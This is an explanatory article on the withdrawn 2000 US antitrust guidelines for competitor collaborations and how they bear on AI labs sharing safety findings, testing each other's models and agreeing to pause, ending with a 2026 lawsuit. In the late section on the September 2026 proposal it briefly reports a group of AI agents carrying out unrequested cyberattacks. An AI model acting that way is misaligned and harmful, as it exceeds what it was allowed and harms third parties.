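# The 2000 US Guidelines on Competitor Collaboration and Safety Cooperation Among AI Labs

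## What did the 2000 guidelines on competitor collaboration say?

The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) were a policy statement by the two agencies that enforce US federal antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). The agencies used it to explain how they decided whether to challenge a joint venture, research partnership or other arrangement between competitors. Writers on AI governance later used the guidelines to work out whether rival AI developers may share safety findings, test one another's models or agree to pause. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, and FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected the same day in the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024).

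The agencies wrote the guidelines because businesses had asked for clarity. Rivals were collaborating more often to enter foreign markets, pay for expensive research or cut costs, and the agencies feared that some would drop useful projects because they believed antitrust law was hostile to such collaboration. The FTC published a draft in October 1999, took comments until February 2000 and approved the final text that April by five votes to none (FTC, 2000).

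### The law behind the guidelines

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover an ordinary business partnership, but the U.S. Supreme Court has long held that section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints, a view it repeated in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). A violation is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and by up to ten years in prison. The DOJ typically prosecutes only clear and intentional violations, such as price fixing.

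The DOJ can bring civil antitrust suits, and only it can seek criminal penalties. The FTC does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but it can bring cases over the same conduct because any violation of that act also violates the FTC's own statute, as the FTC explains in its overview of the antitrust laws. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. Private parties bring most of the suits, according to the FTC. They have a strong incentive to sue because a successful plaintiff recovers three times the damages, plus legal fees, under the U.S. Code provision *Suits by persons injured* (2024).

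Courts apply one of two tests to an agreement between competitors. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets, are illegal whatever their effects, and the defendant may offer no justification. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court described three steps for this test in *American Express*. The plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition that hurts consumers in the relevant market. The defendant must then show a reason why the restraint helps competition. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

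The rule of reason is the default. In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved the per se rule for agreements so plainly harmful that courts can condemn them without an elaborate study of the industry. The case concerned Equilon, a joint venture in which Texaco and Shell had combined their refining and marketing in the western United States. Equilon charged one price for both brands of gasoline, and service station owners called this price fixing. The Court disagreed because the two companies no longer competed in that market and a lawful venture must be able to price its own goods.

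*Dagher* also briefly describes the ancillary restraints doctrine, which is older than the guidelines. The doctrine covers limits that a joint venture places on what its members do outside it. A court asks whether such a limit is a "naked" restraint, whose only purpose is to reduce competition, or is ancillary to the venture's legitimate aims. The Court wrote that a naked restraint is invalid and an ancillary one is valid. The agencies were more guarded in 2000, when they said that a restriction reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project escaped the per se rule but still had to pass the rule of reason.

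### Agreements that were illegal outright

The agencies first asked whether an agreement was of a type that nearly always raises prices or reduces output. If so, they would challenge it as per se illegal. Agreements between competitors to restrict output, by producing, developing or releasing less than they otherwise would, were as suspect as agreements on price.

The agencies made one exception, for companies that were truly combining part of their operations in what the guidelines called an "efficiency-enhancing integration of economic activity". The agencies would then apply the rule of reason even to a restriction on price or output, provided that it was reasonably related to the integration and reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits. Participants would typically pool significant capital, technology or other assets and carry out a business function together, such as research or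 production, in a way that could plausibly benefit consumers. Coordinating decisions alone did not count as integration, even if it saved money or the companies called the arrangement a joint venture. A restriction could be reasonably necessary without being essential, but not if the companies had a practical and significantly less restrictive way to get a comparable result.

The agencies illustrated the point with a hypothetical case about flashlight batteries. Three major producers each hold a patent on a way to make the "Century Battery", which would last 100 years. Anyone else is very unlikely to be able to make one without infringing a patent. Each producer believes that the three together would earn less by selling the new battery than by selling only conventional ones, but any one of them would earn the most by launching first. All three could launch within two years. Conventional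 batteries contain a copper widget, while the Century Battery needs a zinc one. The producers agree to use only copper widgets, which rules out the Century Battery.

The agencies treated the deal as an agreement not to produce the Century Battery, because it ruled out zinc and none of the three producers could launch the battery without it. They took this view even though the deal was written as an agreement about a component and did not mention price. They found no integration, since the producers were not researching, making or selling anything together. The agencies concluded that they would likely challenge the agreement as per se illegal, which would leave the producers no chance to argue that it had good effects. The battery had never been on sale, but the agencies still counted an agreement to hold back a future product as an agreement on output.

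The agencies viewed another hypothetical collaboration more favorably. Two software firms, each with slightly more than 10% of the word-processing market, assign experienced developers to a joint venture to write a better program than either could write alone. The agencies regarded this as real integration. The firms also promise to do no word-processing research outside the venture, because each fears that the other will withhold its best ideas and leave with what it learns. The agencies thought this promise might be reasonably necessary, since a partner's contribution of know-how is hard to check. They were more doubtful about a second promise, to stop selling the firms' existing programs, because marketing contributions are easier to monitor and a contract that specified them might work as well while restricting the firms less. The agencies would have wanted more facts before deciding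 on either promise.

### Weighing harm against benefit

For agreements that passed this first stage, the agencies compared the state of competition under the agreement with what would likely have prevailed without it. An agreement harmed competition if it increased the ability or incentive to raise prices profitably, or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. The agencies looked first at the nature of the agreement, its business purpose and any effects it had already had. Good intentions helped the agencies interpret ambiguous effects but did not rule out a violation.

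The agencies would drop the matter after this first look if the nature of the agreement and the participants' lack of market power together showed that it could do no harm. If harm was obvious, they would challenge the agreement without a detailed market analysis, unless it had overriding benefits. In other cases, they defined the relevant markets, calculated market shares, and assessed how much the participants could and would still compete. A short collaboration that left members free to compete outside it, with their own assets and their own decisions on price and output, caused less concern than a long and exclusive one. The agencies also considered how much money each participant had invested in the venture, whether participants were likely to share sensitive information, and whether new firms could enter the market quickly enough to undo any harm. If this analysis showed no potential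 for harm, they closed the investigation without considering benefits.

If the agencies did find likely harm, they considered "cognizable efficiencies". The participants had to supply evidence that the agencies could verify, and the agencies ignored vague or speculative claims. Savings from an anticompetitive cut in output or service did not count. In one of the agencies' examples, two manufacturers share a sales force and stop demonstrating how each one's product is better than the other's. Their savings from joint sales calls count as a benefit, but their savings from dropping the demonstrations do not, because customers lose useful information. The agencies then weighed the benefits against the harms, which they admitted was "an approximate judgment". The greater the expected harm, the more evidence of benefit they required, and they gave less weight to benefits that would arrive late.

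All of these benefits reached customers through the market, such as lower prices, better quality and earlier access to new products. The agencies rejected any defence that competition itself was unreasonable. Courts are similarly reluctant to grant special treatment on the basis of social aims. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the body that runs US college sports argued that the ordinary rule of reason should not apply to it because its member schools pursue education, not commerce. The justices unanimously rejected this argument and held that requests for such an exemption belong before Congress. Competitors with a public-spirited purpose therefore still have to explain how their agreement helps competition.

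### Sharing information and joint research

Companies that work together have to exchange some information, and the agencies accepted this. A research venture may be impossible unless its members share technology or know-how. The danger lay in competitively sensitive information, which could help rivals to coordinate. Other things being equal, the agencies worried most about:

- information on prices, output, costs or strategic planning;
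- current operations and future business plans, as opposed to historical data;
- data on individual companies, as opposed to aggregates from which nobody could identify a single firm.

Safeguards reduced the concern. Members could, for example, keep their marketing staff out of a research venture or pass sensitive data only to an independent third party. In another appendix example, two small software companies use a joint sales venture that gives both of them a summary of customers' comments on network software in general, but sends comments on each product only to the company that makes it. The agencies would not have investigated further. An exchange of prices, by contrast, can be evidence of a secret agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice says in a paper on information exchange that exchanges likely to affect prices may sometimes be illegal even if the companies have not agreed on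 what to charge.

The agencies considered most research agreements good for competition and typically analysed them under the rule of reason. Congress had already limited antitrust liability for some of these agreements through statutes passed in 1984 and 1993. The agencies also thought that firms were less likely to collude over research than over sales, because firms often do research in secret and so cannot easily check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

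The agencies' main worry was that a joint research project would reduce the total research effort, "for example, by slowing the pace at which R&D efforts are pursued". Consumers might then get fewer or worse products, or wait longer for them. The agencies saw more risk where the participants already dominated a product that the new research might displace, where only firms with special assets could do the research, or where a regulatory approval process made it hard for latecomers to catch up. They saw less risk where many firms could do the research and the rewards for success were large, because outsiders would then often step in if the participants slowed down.

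### The safety zones

The agencies described two "safety zones", classes of collaboration that they would not challenge "absent extraordinary circumstances". "Safety" here refers only to legal safety.

The general zone covered a collaborative venture if the venture and its participants together held no more than 20% of each relevant market in which it might affect competition. Two competitors with 6% each and a venture with 3% would total 15% and be inside the zone, but a third member with 6% would bring the total to 21% and put them outside it. The word-processing partners, with slightly more than 10% each, would have been just over the limit.

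The research zone covered "innovation markets", which consist of the research directed at a particular new or improved product or process and the close substitutes for that research. It applied if at least three other independently controlled research efforts had both the specialized assets or characteristics and the incentive to do research that was a close substitute for the collaboration's own. To judge whether research was a close substitute, the agencies considered, among other things, its scale, timing, funding and access to skilled staff, and whether its owner could bring the result to market. The zone protected a venture only against challenges based on competition in innovation, so the agencies could still challenge the venture for harming competition in the sale of existing products.

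Neither zone covered agreements that were per se illegal, agreements that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis, or collaborations that they would analyse as mergers. The agencies ordinarily used merger analysis when an integration ended all competition between the participants in a market and was not set to expire soon enough, usually within ten years. A collaboration outside the zones was not necessarily unlawful, and the agencies stressed that many such collaborations were harmless or beneficial.

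### Legal force

The guidelines described how two enforcement agencies intended to use their discretion. They did not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so a company that met every condition in the text could still be sued for triple damages by an injured customer, before a judge who was free to disagree with the agencies' analysis. The agencies also warned that the text "cannot remove judgment and discretion in antitrust law enforcement", and this applied even to the safety zones. The U.S. Department of Justice, in a paper on competition rules, calls such zones "not preclusive" and adds that the agencies may still challenge conduct inside them. The guidelines did not cover the setting of technical standards or the effect of a collaboration on rivals outside it, although the agencies warned that either might lead to enforcement.

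## Which kinds of safety cooperation among AI labs would the guidelines have allowed?

The guidelines left room for most cooperation on AI safety, provided it did not limit what each lab built or sold. Rival labs could probably have warned one another about attacks and accidents, tested each other's models and pooled computing power for safety research, as long as they did not share their commercial plans. But the guidelines' safety zones would rarely have covered the largest labs, so these labs would have had to rely on the agencies' case-by-case judgment.

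### How AI governance writers used the guidelines

Early writers on AI governance cited the guidelines only in passing. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition could push AI companies into a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safety work to keep up with each other and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One remedy they proposed was joint research, for example on shared datasets for safety work. They cited the guidelines once, in a parenthesis noting that such projects had to help competition and comply with antitrust law, but did not work out which projects would qualify.

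*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) discusses antitrust in a one-page appendix. It cites the guidelines on the benefits of collaboration, such as new products and shared know-how, and on its possible harms, including slower progress and more uniform products. It also warns that US courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive behavior. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that price competition among them was unsafe, and the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had already chosen competition. The appendix does not apply the guidelines to any particular arrangement between labs.

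Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) is much more thorough, but it covers European Union law. It assesses fourteen forms of cooperation under Article 101, the EU's counterpart to section 1, using the European Commission's guidance. Hua and Belfield expected that cooperation which raised concerns in the EU would probably raise similar ones in the United States. Their practical advice therefore applies fairly well there too, but it is not evidence of how the US agencies would have applied their own guidelines.

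Felstead (2025), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, drew more on the 2000 guidelines in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, though the agencies had already withdrawn them. He quoted them on the benefits and dangers of collaboration, the exception for companies that truly combine operations, and the safety zones. He thought that testing rivals' models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research were unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most such projects would survive a challenge under the rule of reason.

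Felstead was less hopeful about agreements to set prices or divide customers, even well-meant ones. Two labs might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both could afford safety research. Or one lab might serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Courts could condemn either deal under the per se rule. He also saw a considerable risk in agreements to pause development, which he treated as possible output restrictions.

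### Sharing incidents and threats

A warning about a past attack is the easiest case. A lab might discover a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and tell its rivals how it works. This information is technical and does not include prices or plans. The warning becomes riskier if the lab also reveals which customer was harmed, what the repair cost or when the corrected model will go on sale. Labs that exchange warnings make no promises about price or output, so the agencies would have applied the rule of reason.

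Six large companies already run an exchange of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. All of its members signed an agreement in March 2025, which the forum announced in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), they share information about:

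- flaws that attackers could exploit, such as jailbreaks or "data poisoning", which means corrupting the data that a model learns from;
- attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorized access to them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

None of this requires members to reveal prices, costs or customers. Information about capabilities is more sensitive, because a lab that reports a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also shows its rivals how far its research has come. The agencies' usual safeguards would help. For example, the forum could collect the reports itself and pass on a summary that does not identify the lab. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the exchange handles this problem, because when Felstead wrote, the forum had published very few details of how the exchange works.

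Labs that shared information about cyberattacks had some further protection. The agencies issued a separate policy statement on such sharing in 2014, and Congress exempted the exchange of "cyber threat indicators" from antitrust law in 2015. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, saw some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers relevant research shared between AI labs, but thought it too uncertain to rely on.

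### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, each ran their internal safety tests on models that the other had already released, as Felstead describes. Exchanging test results leaves each lab free to decide what to release, so the agencies would have applied the rule of reason. They would have had few grounds for concern, because the models were already public and the tests revealed little about either company's future products.

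Testing a rival's unreleased models is harder to justify under the guidelines, because the tester would learn what the rival's next product can do and might guess when it will go on sale, even if nobody mentions a date. Based on the safeguards in the guidelines, the labs could address this by giving access only to safety staff who have no role in pricing or product planning, or by hiring an independent tester who reports only the safety findings.

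Hua and Belfield preferred an independent tester, because under EU law rivals who monitor each other must show that the arrangement is indispensable, which is difficult if an outsider could do the same job. They added that the tester must not pass secrets between the companies. In 2008 an EU court upheld a finding that a Swiss consultancy had broken competition law by helping to run a chemicals cartel, even though it was not active in the chemicals market. If only rival labs have the skills to run the tests, Hua and Belfield advised them to share only the information the tests require and to forbid any other use of it by contract.

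They were more worried about "heads-up" notices, in which a lab tells its rivals about research or a product before release so that they can raise safety objections. Such a notice reveals future plans, and the discussion that follows gives the labs a chance to agree on a delay. Likewise, under the 2000 guidelines, an exchange of test results would have come under the rule of reason, but a joint promise to hold back any model that failed could have counted as an output restriction.

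### Joint safety research and shared computing

Joint research fits the guidelines best. Labs that contribute researchers, know-how and computers to a common project are combining assets, so the rule of reason would have applied to the project and to any limits on members that the project reasonably needed. Members could have shared safety methods, experimental results and the computing time that the experiments used with little antitrust risk.

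Shared computing calls for more care. Hua and Belfield considered a lab's records of its computing use highly sensitive, because computing is a key part of the lab's costs. The FTC and U.S. Department of Justice had made a related point about joint purchasing in 2000, noting that companies can project or monitor their rivals' output if they know how much of an input those rivals buy. A small shared cluster for safety experiments would reveal little, but a joint purchase of chips for all of the members' work could reveal when each lab planned to train its next model and how large that model would be.

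The agencies also considered how much of their assets the members had to contribute. A company that commits most of its specialized assets to a venture may be unable to compete outside it, even if the contract allows it to. Labs could have avoided this problem by lending the project a small, fixed share of their computing power.

The guidelines weighed benefits to consumers in the affected market, but AI accidents can also hurt people who never bought the product, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out. Safety research may be most valuable to these people. The agencies could have counted a model that is safer for its users as a better product, but they had no obvious way to count a lower risk of disaster for everyone else. This limitation would have mattered only if they had first found that the project was likely to harm competition.

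### Would the safety zones have helped?

Suppose that six comparable labs each have a sixth of the market for advanced AI models, and each does its own research on detecting deception by AI systems. Nobody else has the resources to do similar research. Some of the labs then form a joint venture to do this research. The research zone required at least three other independent efforts, while the general zone allowed a combined market share of up to 20%.

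| Labs in the venture | Independent efforts left | Within the research zone? | Combined market share | Within the general zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 33% | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 50% | No |
| 4 | 2 | No | 67% | No |
| 5 | 1 | No | 83% | No |
| 6 | 0 | No | 100% | No |

A venture of two or three labs would have been within the research zone. But if the venture might also have affected competition in selling AI models, even two labs would have been far over the general zone's limit. A two-lab venture could also have fallen outside the research zone if two of the four other labs lacked the staff, computers or incentive to do similar research, because only two outside efforts would then have counted.

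The example also shows why the zones suited safety work badly. A safety method does more good when more labs adopt it, as does a warning when more labs hear it, but each new member brought a venture closer to the zone's limits or further past them. Felstead, who favors new guidelines, concedes that the market-share and research limits "would likely not prove helpful" to frontier labs.

The zones mattered less if many organizations could do the research. The FTC and U.S. Department of Justice defined a separate market for research only when the ability to do it depended on specialized assets or characteristics of particular firms. Some safety research requires access to the largest models, but universities and small non-profits can do other kinds. The agencies would have had little reason to fear that a few labs could hold back progress on those other kinds by cooperating.

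### The 1993 research act

Labs that want more protection than the guidelines offered can turn to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Unlike the guidelines, the act binds courts, including in private suits and in cases under similar state laws. The agencies' withdrawal of the guidelines did not affect the act.

The act requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule. If the members notify the DOJ and the FTC of the venture, they can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. A customer who proved a loss of $10 million would recover $10 million, not $30 million. The act also allows a venture that wins such a suit to seek its legal fees.

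The National Cooperative Research and Production Act's definition of a joint venture covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably include exchanging technical benchmarks and joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He adds that labs that merely exchange informal warnings may not qualify, because the rule-of-reason provision covers companies "making or performing a contract" to carry out a venture.

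The act does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices or marketing between members unless the venture reasonably requires them. It also does not protect agreements that divide markets or restrict how members market, distribute or provide products. Such conduct is not automatically illegal. Felstead believes that a pause in development would probably also fall outside the act's protection.

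Economists' standard argument for treating joint research leniently is that research benefits people other than those who pay for it, so a company acting alone cannot capture the full return. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, made this argument in a 2026 comment. It applies with some force to safety research, since a lab that discovers how to prevent a disaster captures only a small part of the benefit.

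### Has fear of antitrust law deterred cooperation?

The FTC and US Department of Justice wrote the guidelines partly to calm this fear, and noted in them that they had brought relatively few civil cases against collaborations between competitors in the previous two decades. In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Anthropic asked regulators to issue guidance on which forms of AI safety coordination antitrust law permits. The guidelines were still in force then, so they had evidently not settled the question for Anthropic.

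Felstead concludes that labs are avoiding deep cooperation for fear of legal, financial and reputational damage. This is plausible, but he does not name a project that a lab dropped for this reason. He notes that no lab had yet asked for a business review letter, in which the DOJ states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. He suggests that labs may fear the DOJ would refuse to answer, which would leave them more exposed than before. It is equally possible that they did not think the problem was serious enough to ask.

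Labs have reasons besides antitrust law to limit their cooperation. When Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explained in 2019 why research collaboration was still limited, they listed commercial secrecy, the difficulty of separating research from proprietary systems, security and the practical problems of working across borders, but not antitrust law.

AI labs kept cooperating on safety after the guidelines were withdrawn in December 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement about three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. This is rough evidence that legal uncertainty was not the main obstacle. The law may still have slowed or limited cooperation. The Forum had spent about a year defining the scope of the exchange with its members' experts and lawyers, and the result was narrow. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have kept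 to public models because they feared scrutiny, though ordinary commercial secrecy would explain this just as well.

Cooperation continued in 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the forum had put its information-sharing system into operation, and the forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee the same in June. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* (2026), a web article that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April that they were using the forum to share ways of detecting "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more advanced one. Copied models can undercut the labs on price, which gave the labs a commercial motive and makes the case weak evidence about purely protective cooperation. A joint effort against cheaper rivals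 also raises antitrust questions of its own.

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

Opinions differ on how much the legal uncertainty matters. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association with an interest in lighter rules, told the agencies that the withdrawal had left businesses "without meaningful regulatory certainty". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The evidence best supports a modest version of the deterrence claim, that uncertainty may have made cooperation slower and shallower but did not prevent it.

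Labs that cooperate still risk a lawsuit. Within a week of the news about OpenAI's work with its rivals, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a private antitrust suit against the four companies. The suit alleges that they coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers.

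## Could competing labs lawfully agree to pause or slow development?

Rival AI labs would run a serious legal risk in the United States if they signed an agreement to pause or slow development. Each lab may pause on its own, and all of them may pause if a statute requires it. The difficult cases are those in which labs act through a shared tester or respond to one another's public statements. The 2000 guidelines would not have removed the risk even while they were in force, because their safety zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

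### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated pausing*, a plan for AI developers to stop work when tests reveal a dangerous capability. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal for a pause. As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
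2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too pause work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

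The legal risk depends mainly on who promises what to whom, and Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the first, voluntary pausing, labs promise nothing and face only public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this, but it may also achieve little. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all labs to pause training for six months, but no lab did.

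Under the second version, a pausing agreement, the labs contract with one another to hire an outside evaluator, to tell the others when a model fails and to pause until they meet the thresholds. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn this under the per se rule, since competitors would be promising each other to develop and supply less.

The third version replaces that contract with a shared auditor. Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails, or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. If one lab's model turned out to be good at designing biological weapons, a second lab would have to withdraw its own similar model, even if that model had passed every test. Felstead considers this version more defensible than a direct contract because an independent auditor and objective tests could help the labs argue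 for the rule of reason, by analogy with cases in which competitors have to coordinate to offer a product at all. But one lab's failed test would still reduce another's output, and each lab would promise to pause knowing that its rivals had made the same promise. He also raises the possibility that the auditor could act as a standard-setting body, since a 2004 statute gives such bodies rule-of-reason treatment for their standards work.

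The fourth version is a pause required by law. Labs that stop work because a statute orders them to are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears.

### Is there an agreement?

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so anyone who challenges a pause must show that the labs agreed to it. The Supreme Court made this harder in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court threw out the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. By the same logic, if four labs each delay a model after the same alarming accident, the similar delays do not prove an agreement.

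This defence is strong when labs really do decide separately, but much weaker for the kind of pause that safety advocates want. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that it expected Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff. Duties to notify rivals, compliance checks and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but they are also evidence of an agreement and its terms.

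A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral policy can become an agreement. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but a rival would presumably have to accept its help, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Felstead concludes that keeping the promise could break section 1, though he doubts that its vague conditions will ever be met.

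A company that invites rivals to collude risks FTC action even if none of them accepts. The FTC has brought such cases under the FTC Act, and in 2006 it settled one with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, over remarks on a call with investors. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under that Act, so this risk comes only from the FTC.

### Is slower improvement an output restriction?

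If the labs did agree, the next dispute would be over whether they had restricted output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors under the per se rule. AI labs that slowed their research could still sell as many subscriptions as customers wanted, so a pause differs from an agreement to make fewer cars. But in their Century Battery example, the agencies treated an agreement to hold back a future product as an output restriction, and a model that never reaches the market is similar.

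The comparison is closest for a cap on the rate of progress, because the cap is meant to cause delay. A common test that every model must pass before release is easier to defend. The test may delay some models, but a lab can release a model as soon as it passes. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason.

Labs could also argue that a safety pause is too unfamiliar for the per se rule. Felstead cites *NCAA* to show that courts may decline to apply the rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when an industry needs some cooperation to have a product at all. The case offers labs only limited help. The Court said it avoided the per se rule because sports teams need to agree on rules, not because it lacked experience with the arrangement. AI labs have no comparable need, since each can build a model alone. The Court still struck down the college sports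 body's limits on televised football under the rule of reason.

Two years earlier, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society*, doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges knew too little about health care to apply the per se rule. The Court rejected this argument, so labs could not avoid the rule just because AI is a new industry. They would have to show that the agreement itself is unusual. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a short pause after a failed test, but weak for a general limit on the speed of research.

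A third argument is that the pause is an ancillary restraint, which a court would judge under the rule of reason because it supports a legitimate joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), a federal appeals court applied that rule to two retailers that had built a shared building and agreed not to sell certain of each other's products. Without that agreement, each retailer would have had reason to fear losing customers to the other.

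Labs could make a similar case for a joint testing program. A lab might refuse to open an unreleased model to outside testers if rivals could learn of a failure and rush out their own models while it made repairs. A promise by rivals to pause their releases briefly might then be reasonably necessary to get the lab to take part. This argument weakens as the pause gets longer or broader. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 while they continued to compete, so a plaintiff could say that joint testing works without a pause. The argument fails if the labs have no joint project and are only coordinating their decisions. But it is probably the best defence available for a narrow pause tied to real joint testing.

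### Does safety count as a benefit?

A lab that avoided the per se rule would still have to show how the pause helps competition. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, endangering "public health, safety, and welfare".

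The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition, and that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. It did not consider whether the society was right about the danger. It called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services, noting that many ordinary products can cause serious harm if badly made.

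Labs that defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI development reckless would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that advanced AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. This might move a judge, but it is a weak legal argument because the 1978 decision was based on what courts may consider, not on how large the danger was.

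Labs would do better to argue that safety is part of a product's quality. Business customers may buy more AI services if they trust that the models will not leak their data or attack other companies' computers. If joint testing with short pauses gave customers that confidence, it could increase sales. The *Professional Engineers* decision does not rule out this argument, because the argument concerns competition and customers.

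A plaintiff could answer that each lab can improve and advertise its own safety without coordinating with anyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this argument some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which describes Anthropic's strategy as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

### The September 2026 proposal

A coordinated slowdown became a practical proposal during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

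Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. And a large group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

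- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm the result, not halting training or technical progress. However, an agreement can violate Section 1 without requiring a complete halt, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could still count as an output restriction. He also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible answer to the fear of falling behind,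 but an antitrust lawyer could also read it as an offer to remove the competitive penalty for slowing down.

He knew the second step was legally difficult and said some forms of coordination would need government support. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the Associated Press (2026) quoted his suggestion that the government mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver limited to conversations might not cover an agreement to slow down, which is the riskier part of the plan.

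Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to the same report. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates this remark to two days after the essay. A day later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

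### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide.

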